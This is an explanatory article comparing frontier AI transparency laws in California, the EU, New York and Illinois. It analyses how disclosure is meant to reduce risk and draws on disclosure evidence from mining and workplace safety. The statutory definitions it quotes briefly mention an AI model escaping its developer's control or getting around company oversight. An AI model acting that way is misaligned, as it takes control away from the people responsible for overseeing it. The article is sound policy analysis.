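# How frontier AI transparency and safety-framework laws are meant to reduce risk, and where the reasoning can fail

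## What do the transparency laws require developers to disclose?

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to send some other information to a public authority. California enacted the first such law in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own. The European Union's general AI law, the AI Act, imposes comparable duties, which a voluntary code of practice explains in detail. The three state laws require developers to disclose information but do not set how safe their models must be, while the European rules go somewhat further.

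A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, as a proxy. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has heavier duties.

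Developers disclose most of the information in two kinds of document. A safety framework covers the whole company. It describes which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for (such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack unaided), what test result would count as a warning, and what the developer will do then. A transparency report, which developers usually call a system card or model card, covers a single model and comes out when the developer releases it. Someone who has both documents can check, at least in principle, whether the developer followed its framework for that model.

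### From voluntary frameworks to statute

Developers were writing safety frameworks before any law required them. Ahead of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed practices those policies might contain. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a legally non-binding promise to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk.

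California's first attempt at a law, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 and would have required much more than publication. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, describes SB 1047's requirements. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, including the means to shut a model down completely. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and the bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Outside auditors would have checked compliance under standards set by a new state board, and the Attorney General could have demanded unredacted records.

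Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill would also impose stringent standards on a large system's most basic functions, even if no one was using it in a high-risk setting. But Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he appointed a working group of academics and policy experts. Their June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53, which he signed on September 29, 2025.

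SB 53 addresses only part of the objection in the veto. It still selects developers by computing power and revenue. Its only provision for changing technology is a yearly review in which the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions to the legislature. SB 53 also dropped the vetoed bill's safety standards. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists among the omissions the shutdown capability, the duties before training, the annual audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to the Assembly committee, late amendments to SB 53 removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and moved risk assessments of models in internal use from public disclosures to confidential reports to the state.

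### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It addresses catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident involving a frontier model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

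Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the first duty of a large frontier developer is to publish a safety framework on its website that describes how it "approaches" ten matters. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and its handling of risks from internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. Because a developer has to describe only how it approaches outside assessment, writing "we rely on our own staff" would, on a plain reading, cover that point.

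The second duty is to implement and comply with the published framework. If a developer breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the company still decides what the framework says and may revise it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The third disclosure is the transparency report, due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must publish a short version that gives a web address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took under their framework. Because these are assessments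 "conducted pursuant to" the framework, the framework largely determines what the report has to cover, and a developer that never committed to testing for a particular danger has no test of it to summarise.

The statute requires this report when a developer releases a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party. A fourth duty covers models used only inside the company. Large developers must send Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they name another "reasonable schedule" in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. Developers file them through Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

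Fifth, any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event, most of which involve actual death or injury. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also file reports, but they cannot read the developers' reports, which, like the internal-use summaries, are exempt from records requests. Starting on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregate account each year of the incidents it has reviewed.

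Finally, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and large developers may not mislead about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it could cover a blog post or an executive's interview.

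Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, so far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no clause letting the Attorney General ask for unredacted copies. The act separately protects some employees who report dangers or violations.

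### The European Union

In Europe, the main requirements are in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the European Commission body that supervises these models), give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to also evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

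These duties are binding but general. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one accepted way of meeting them. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover the duties in Article 53. Its Safety and Security chapter covers those in Article 55, which apply only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks for the same two documents as SB 53, but developers send them to the AI Office instead. They must send the framework unredacted within five business days of approving it, and the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith can have up to 15 more business days for the report if it hands over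 an interim one. The Model Report contains much more than the summary SB 53 requires. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also supply all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that others can interpret the results independently.

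The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A signatory has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights.

Signatories disclose less to the public. They need to publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. They don't need to publish a Model Report summary if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

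A company that signs the Code can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by adhering to it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this means less administrative work and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. However, the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

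The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to meet its transparency and copyright duties some other way. Meta declined to sign, and the main Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. An amending regulation that came into force in July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not delay the enforcement powers over general-purpose models. On August 24, the AI Office sent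 providers its first formal requests for information, which included additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. The act still differs from SB 53 in two ways that affect disclosure. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.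 The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three state laws very similar in scope and substance, with one prominent exception. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, and neither of the other states does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to make disclosures to the state begins on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028. Until 2027, California's is the only one of the three laws in effect.

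### Who sees what

The last column of the table holds material that a developer may keep to itself unless an investigation or a lawsuit brings it out.

| Law | Goes to the public | Goes only to an authority | No routine duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Safety framework; transparency report at each release | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Redacted passages; the full assessments behind the summaries |
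| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California, with incident reports due in 72 hours | Much as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much as in California, with the framework from January 2028 | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| EU AI Act, for signatories of the Code (enforceable since August 2026) | Summary of training data; summaries of framework and Model Report where necessary for managing systemic risk | Full framework; full Model Report; incident reports; further technical detail on request | Passages that national security law keeps secret |

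California thus requires more disclosure to the public than the EU does, but less to officials. Anyone can read a large developer's framework, apart from the redactions, but no Californian agency routinely receives the test results behind it. The EU's AI Office receives both the framework and the test results, while the public may get a summary or nothing. The difference in public disclosure is smaller in practice, because a developer that sells in both places has to publish its framework for California anyway.

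### Who decides how safe is safe enough

SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the Assembly committee. Suppose one developer writes that it will withhold any model that gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and another writes that it will consider further safeguards for such a model. Both have met the duty to publish a threshold and a response. If both then release such a model, only the first has broken the law, so a company that promises more has more ways to violate the statute. The statute mentions due care in proportion to foreseeable risk only in the legislature's opening findings, where it creates no obligation.

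New York's law also largely lets developers set their own level of safety, now that its ban on unreasonable risk has been removed. Illinois adds an auditor to check compliance, but the only level of safety the auditor can check against is the one in the developer's own framework.

Under the European code's chapter by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add mitigations and assess the model again, and where necessary restrict the model or take it off the market. The signatory writes its own test of acceptability, within limits. It must normally define risk tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The signatory must also estimate when it expects to have a model that reaches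 the next tier, and leave a safety margin in case tests understate a model's abilities or safeguards fail. Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The Code sets no numerical limit on added risk. In Europe too, the developer first decides how much is acceptable, but it must defend that decision in writing to an office that can ask for more evidence, demand access to the model and, since August 2026, order a recall.

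## How is disclosure supposed to make AI safer, and how can that be tested?

Publishing a safety framework makes a model safer only if someone reads the framework and then acts in a way that gives the developer a reason to take more care or lets an authority step in. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the working group report on which SB 53 draws, calls transparency an "instrumental, rather than terminal, goal" and concedes that its effects are often hard to measure because they are diffuse and indirect.

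The reasoning that connects disclosure to safety is scattered across the California Report, the legislature's findings at the head of SB 53, the recitals (explanatory preamble) of the EU's AI Act, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a later study of how to put SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* was written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report. Together these documents contain at least five routes from disclosure to lower risk. None of them separates the routes or spells out every link, so the links and assumptions below are a reconstruction.

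### The reputational route

Bommasani and colleagues observe that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify a technology's harms, partly because governments have limited resources. They conclude that policy should often favour public disclosure. If everyone can see what each company does about safety, a company that does less than its rivals will stand out and attract scrutiny.

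1. The developer publishes information that distinguishes careful practice from careless practice. This assumes that it tests for the right dangers and does not bury bad results in vague wording.
2. Outsiders read the documents and understand them. This assumes that enough people have both the expertise and the time.
3. Some of them publicly criticise what falls short. This assumes that the experts can afford to offend a company they may depend on for access, funding or work.
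4. The criticism costs the developer something it values, such as customers or recruits. This assumes that those people hear the criticism and care about it.
5. The developer makes its practice safer. This assumes that it cannot quiet its critics more cheaply with better public relations.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have given outsiders more information. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which analyzes the July text, developers would have had to say how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. Their transparency reports would also have stated how much access a hired evaluator had before release and how the developer limited what the evaluator could say about the results. The enacted law requires only a summary of how far third parties were involved.

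### The legal route

SB 53 requires developers to comply with their published frameworks and bans misleading statements, so the Attorney General can hold a developer to its own statements. Bommasani and colleagues expect private lawsuits to add to this pressure, because companies with suspect practices would be the most exposed to liability, while a company could reduce its exposure by adopting sound practices, publishing them and having them independently verified.

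1. The developer promises something specific enough to break. This assumes that fear of a penalty does not lead it to promise less.
2. Someone outside the company learns of a breach. This assumes that an employee, an evaluator or an accident brings the evidence out.
3. The Attorney General brings a case and wins. This assumes technical expertise and the will to take on a large local employer.
4. The penalty is big enough to matter. This assumes either a large fine or a large loss of reputation on top of a small one.
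5. The developer keeps its promise. This assumes that it would find rewriting the framework more costly than obeying it.

Late amendments weakened this route in two ways. According to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest "large" developer. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which now cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a breach would not be covered. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, California may end up enforcing the law only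 in fairly egregious cases.

### The authority route

Some disclosures are meant for officials, who can do things that the public cannot. According to the legislature's findings in AGORA's copy of the statute, timely incident reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". Similarly, under Recital 115 of the AI Act, if a model causes a serious incident despite the provider's precautions, the provider should promptly tell the Commission and national authorities what happened and what might correct it.

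1. The developer notices a dangerous event and reports it. This assumes that it is looking for such events, that the legal definition covers them and that it would rather report than stay quiet.
2. Officials understand what the report means. This assumes that they have technical staff and enough detail to work from.
3. Officials have a power that fits the problem. This assumes that some law lets them restrict the model or order a fix.
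4. They use that power before more harm occurs. This assumes that they can move faster than the danger does.

Bommasani and colleagues themselves identify weaknesses in the first two links. Definitions may be unclear, agencies may lack the capacity to investigate, and companies may underreport even when the law compels them to report. They put the cost of running the US federal system for mandatory cyber-incident reports at billions of dollars over ten years. They also find that reporting works best when the regulator and the company both want to solve the problem, which may not hold for an incident that would embarrass the company or delay a product.

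*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) adds that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. California's third link is also weak. Cal OES may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or another state agency, but unlike the European Commission, it cannot order a developer to withdraw a model under SB 53.

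### The assurance route

Developers may also be an audience for each other's disclosures. Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, says in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the bill turns companies' voluntary commitments into law to "establish a level playing field". The argument is that a company that wants to spend another month on testing may not dare to if it suspects its rivals are skipping theirs.

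1. The duty to disclose covers every rival that matters. This assumes that no serious competitor is beyond the law's reach.
2. Developers believe what their rivals publish. This assumes that someone can verify it.
3. Each developer is willing to be careful as long as the others are. This assumes that it sees some benefit in safety beyond what it can sell.
4. Standards then rise, or at least hold. This assumes that developers copy the most careful company and not the least.

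Whether the third assumption holds depends on which game describes the developers' situation. In an assurance game, each player's best choice is to be careful if the others are careful and to cut corners if they aren't, so credible information about the others can move everyone to the better outcome, where all are careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cutting corners whatever the others do. Disclosure then lets each developer confirm that its rivals are cutting corners too, but doesn't change what any of them does. Bommasani and colleagues predict a "race to the top" from disclosure coupled with third-party verification, but California has enacted only the disclosure.

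### The evidence route

Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may expose society to serious harm. On this view, SB 53 is partly a way of collecting evidence. The state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims and learn what a later law should contain.

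1. Disclosures contain something lawmakers did not already know. This assumes that companies reveal their problems as well as their successes.
2. Lawmakers receive it in a form they can use. This assumes that anonymised, aggregated reports keep enough detail.
3. They pass a stronger law. This assumes political support, and that the federal government does not override the states.
4. The law takes effect in time to reduce the risk. This assumes that legislation can keep up with AI development.

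The legislature anticipated such a step in its findings, at least for smaller developers, whose future models it said may require "additional legislation". By November 2026, the governor's office had described next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Unlike the other routes, this one can work even when developers ignore the spirit of the law. Repeated careless or evasive disclosures would mean the reputational route had failed, but they might persuade a legislature to set a safety standard.

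### What general theories of disclosure add

Lawmakers have tried disclosure in many other fields, with mixed results. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, draws a general model from such cases, called the action cycle. In this model, users notice the information and use it in their decisions, and the discloser then notices the change in their behavior and changes its own conduct in response. This can happen only if the information becomes part of decisions that people already make. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window does that well because customers see it when choosing where to eat.

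Few people see a safety framework when they are making a decision it could inform. Those most likely to are companies choosing a model to build a product on. Recital 101 of the AI Act relies partly on these companies, saying that they need a good understanding of a model to integrate it and to meet their own legal duties. But their reasons for wanting information may have little to do with catastrophe. A bank choosing a model wants to know whether it will leak customer data or make errors, and would rarely lose money because the same model could help someone else culture a virus.

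People also can't protect themselves from catastrophic risk by acting on information, as they usually can with other risks. Someone who stops smoking lowers their own risk of cancer, but someone who cancels a chatbot subscription is no safer from a pandemic that another user starts. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society. Any pressure on developers therefore has to come from people who act for reasons other than self-protection, such as journalists, campaigners, regulators and the developers' own staff.

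The sociologist Ray Pawson reached a compatible view in *Evidence and Policy and Naming and Shaming* (2002), which studied public disclosure as a sanction. He broke naming and shaming into four steps: someone identifies the poor performer, someone publicises the finding, the wider community imposes a sanction, and the named party changes its behaviour. Each step can fail separately. The same measure can also work on one target and not on another, since its effect depends on whether the named party cares what the community thinks and is able to change. Pawson asked for whom and in what circumstances such measures work, rather than averaging their results.

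### When silence reveals bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that companies might disclose unflattering facts even when no law requires it, because the public will assume the worst about a company that stays silent.

Suppose that every developer has a true safety score between 0 and 100, that the scores are evenly spread, and that customers prefer safer developers. If nobody discloses, customers assume a score of 50 for everyone, so each developer above 50 gains by revealing its score. Once those developers have disclosed, the silent ones average 25, and everyone above 25 has a reason to disclose. This process, which economists call unravelling, repeats and halves the silent group's average each time, until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by disclosing.

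The argument depends on several conditions, most of which are hard to meet in frontier AI. Disclosures have to be truthful, or at least easy to check. They also have to do little harm, but a detailed account of a model's capabilities with pathogens might help an attacker or a competitor. The audience has to care about the quality being disclosed and know that the company has the information. That last condition fails if a developer might never have run the test. Its silence could then mean either a bad result or no result, so a developer with a bad result can stay silent and look the same as one that never tested.

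People must also draw the right conclusion when nothing is disclosed, and they often don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) reports laboratory games in which players who received no disclosure were not suspicious enough, and players with poor results profited by withholding them.

A disclosure mandate helps by making silence unlawful, and a ban on false statements makes disclosures more believable. The mandate does less about tests that nobody ran, since a developer's own framework largely determines which tests it has to report. Partial disclosure raises the same problem as silence, in a milder form. If a transparency report says only that a model scored "below the threshold", a reader who followed Grossman and Milgrom would assume the worst, that it scored just below.

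### Seeing without knowing, and transparency washing

A deeper objection is that a person can see a system without understanding it or having any power over it. *Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) makes this case and lists ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account. Disclosure can tell people about a problem they have no power to fix, which only makes them cynical. A company can also hide an important fact by releasing it among many unimportant ones. Looking inside a complex system may not explain much, because its behaviour arises from the way software, data and people interact.

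The California Report (Bommasani et al.) accepts part of this. It says that the value of developers' disclosures is limited by what developers know, and that developers alone cannot fully understand the technology or its harms. Disclosures would therefore have gaps even if every company were completely honest. The report gives this as one of its main reasons for having outside researchers test the models too.

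Other critics think disclosure can be worse than useless. The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute used the term "transparency washing" in 2021 for the way technology companies embrace transparency while avoiding harder questions about their power. A company could publish a long framework, earn credit for openness, and cite the framework whenever someone proposes a binding safety standard.

Bommasani and colleagues address this charge by name. They argue that public disclosure makes accountability much more likely, provided that clear standards exist to judge the companies by, because governments, the media, civil society and researchers can all use the information. They add that a concrete plan for analysing the information and basing decisions on it can turn disclosure into real progress.

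Both replies depend on conditions that SB 53 only partly meets. The law makes frameworks public, but it sets no standards for their content and gives no agency the job of analysing them. Cal OES has to review incident reports, which is a narrower task. The replies are therefore a better defence of the regime that the California Report recommended than of the law California passed. They also leave open the empirical question of whether lawmakers become less willing to pass safety standards once a disclosure law is in place, as the critics' argument implies, or more willing, as the evidence route implies.

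### How reliable does each link have to be?

A causal chain can be unlikely to hold even when each link is likely to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that a chain has five links and each has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones held. The chance that the whole chain holds is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Having several routes raises the chance that at least one works. If two such routes were entirely independent, that chance would be 1 − (1 − 0.33)², or about 0.55. But most routes begin with a developer publishing something informative, so they are not independent. If two routes share that first link and differ in the other four, the chance is 0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.8⁴)²], or about 0.52.

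Sharing a link lowers the combined chance only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.52, but it also limits how much extra routes can help. If they all depend on the same opening link, the total can never exceed 0.8, however many routes are added. A fault in the shared link also does more damage than a fault in a later one. If the shared link drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the two routes' combined chance halves to 0.26, whereas the same drop in one later link of a single route lowers it only to 0.42.

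In practice, the links between disclosure and safer AI hold to varying degrees, and the failure of one can make others more likely to fail. For instance, if no outsider can verify a transparency report, critics, prosecutors and rival developers can all rely on it less.

### Why counting catastrophes cannot settle the matter

Catastrophes are too rare for their frequency to show whether these laws work. Suppose the laws cut the yearly probability of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, which would be a great success. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would then be about 95%, compared with about 90% without the laws. Someone who was initially 50% confident that the laws worked should be only about 51% confident after ten years without a catastrophe.

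An analyst who already knew the old rate exactly would need roughly 2,000 years of data for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Over that period, one would expect about 20 catastrophes at the higher rate and 10 at the lower. An analyst who had to estimate both rates would need about 3,700 years of data with the laws and another 3,700 without them. Both calculations assume that nothing else changes, which is unrealistic for AI even over one year.

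Smaller incidents happen more often and could supply more data, but a reporting law affects how many incidents are reported as well as how many occur. If Cal OES receives twice as many reports next year, models may have become more dangerous, or developers may have started looking harder for incidents. Comparing companies just above and just below the legal thresholds would not help much either, because so few companies train frontier models.

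### Testing the links one at a time

The alternative is to check whether each link holds. Political scientists do this within a single case using a method called process tracing. They ask what traces a cause would leave if it had produced an effect, then look for those traces. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts such evidence by how much it proves.

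A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain plausible. If a developer added a safeguard in March and the criticism that supposedly caused it came out in May, the explanation fails. If the criticism came out in January, the explanation remains possible, but so do many others. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing one barely weakens it. For example, an internal email with the words "we are delaying the release because of this article" would nearly prove that the article caused the delay, but companies seldom write such things down and even more seldom publish them.

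Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose an analyst gives a link a 50% chance of holding. A hoop-type sign would appear 95% of the time if the link held and 60% if it didn't. Finding that sign raises the analyst's confidence only to 61%, while not finding it lowers it to 11%. A smoking-gun sign would appear 20% of the time if the link held and 1% if it didn't. Finding that sign raises confidence from 50% to 95%, while not finding it lowers it only to 45%.

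The table gives one observable sign for each link. Most of these signs are closer to hoop tests, so failing to see one over several years would be more informative than seeing it once.

| Route | Link | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reputational | Developer publishes informative material | Independent readers of a transparency report agree on whether the model crossed a threshold |
| | Outsiders read and understand it | Outside analyses discuss specific passages and test results |
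| | Critics object | Named experts or groups publicly identify a shortfall |
| | Criticism is costly | A customer, investor or recruit gives it as a reason for walking away |
| | Practice improves | The developer adds a test or safeguard after the criticism, beyond new wording |
| Legal | Promise is specific | The framework names a test result and the action that must follow |
| | Someone discovers a breach | A complaint or leak shows what the developer did and when |
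| | Attorney General acts | A lawsuit, settlement or formal demand |
| | Penalty matters | The developer spends more on compliance, or warns its investors of the risk |
| | Developer keeps its promise | It delays or restricts a model because its framework says so |
| Authority | Developer reports the event | Incidents that later become public turn out to be in the authority's files |
| | Officials understand it | They ask follow-up questions that the report did not answer |
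| | Officials have a fitting power | They issue an order, or refer the case to an agency that can |
| | They act in time | The order comes before a second, similar incident |
| Assurance | All serious rivals disclose | Every developer at the frontier publishes comparable documents |
| | Rivals believe each other | A developer cites a rival's disclosures when explaining its own decision |
| | Developers will be careful if others are | A developer commits to a costly measure on condition that others adopt it |
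| | Standards rise | A less careful company adopts a measure soon after a rival discloses it |
| Evidence | Disclosures contain news | A report contradicts what officials had assumed |
| | Lawmakers receive it | A hearing or bill analysis cites it |
| | They pass a stronger law | The new rule addresses the problem that the disclosure revealed |
| | The law arrives in time | It takes effect before the danger it addresses is widespread |

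SB 53 produces some of this evidence by requiring large developers to publicly justify changes to their frameworks, but the stated reasons may not be the real ones. A company could credit its critics for a change it had already planned, or describe a weakened commitment as a technical correction.

Even when every sign in a route appears, something other than the law may have caused them. John Mayne, an evaluator who worked for the Canadian government, developed contribution analysis for cases like this, with no comparison group. The evaluator writes down how a programme is supposed to work, gathers evidence on each step, and sets out the resulting account and its weak points. They then look for rival explanations, collect more evidence where the account is weakest, and revise it. The result is a reasoned judgement on whether the programme made a difference, usually without a figure for how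 much.

Voluntary frameworks and the EU's duties both came before California's SB 53, so a framework that appeared in 2026 is weak evidence that the law had any effect. A change that only SB 53 required would be stronger evidence. One example is the summaries of risk from internal use that developers send to Cal OES, but outsiders cannot read them.

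## What have disclosure laws achieved in other industries?

Disclosure laws in other industries are easier to test than SB 53 because they cover thousands of mines, factories, water systems or restaurants. Often a law covers some sites but not similar ones, so economists can compare how much each group changed, which is called a difference-in-differences study. If violations fell by 30% where companies had to disclose and by 10% where they didn't, economists would attribute the 20-point difference to the law. This is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the law, and the field's most famous result may not meet that condition.

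### Mines and workplaces

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mine operators that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial-markets regulator, to list their safety violations, citations and mining deaths in those reports. They must also file a separate notice when they receive certain serious safety orders. The SEC implemented these requirements in *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011).

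Dodd-Frank's mine-safety disclosure rule only moved information to where investors look, because another agency already published the same records on its website. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines under the rule with mines whose owners don't file with the SEC. They found that the rule reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%, but also lowered productivity by 0.9%, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, where three of them worked. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* notes that the study covered 151 SEC-registered owners and counted citations per hour of inspection. Fewer inspections therefore can't explain the drop in citations.

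Congress passed the rule a few months after an explosion killed 29 miners at a mine owned by a listed company, Massey Energy, so listed companies may have faced extra pressure unrelated to the rule. But investors did react to the filings themselves. Chicago Booth reports that when a company disclosed a serious order in an SEC filing, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the website.

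Publicity can also change the behaviour of companies that it doesn't name. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff ($40,000 in most regions). *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, so any difference in how nearby workplaces later behaved should be due to the publicity. According to Johnson's 2017 draft, OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so companies are unlikely to have arranged to stay below it.

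Johnson's online appendix reports that when a fine was just above the cutoff for a press release, inspectors later found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres than when the fine was just below it. But OSHA did not apply the cutoff strictly, and crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the estimated effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, which is a 73% fall from the usual 2.3. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations.

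Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The 2017 draft gave a figure of "at least 40", so this comparison is much less certain than the finding that neighbouring workplaces improved.

In more unionised areas, press releases led to about 1.8 fewer violations at other workplaces within 10 kilometres, but they had no measurable effect where few workplaces had unions. Johnson infers that employers were trying to avoid costly demands from their workers. Business customers sometimes reacted too. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer a week after a press release about it, according to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson teaches. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reports that the Trump administration ended the policy in 2017.

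OSHA writes its press releases about violations that government inspectors found, whereas under SB 53 an AI developer looks for problems itself and writes its own transparency report.

### Drinking water and toxic chemicals

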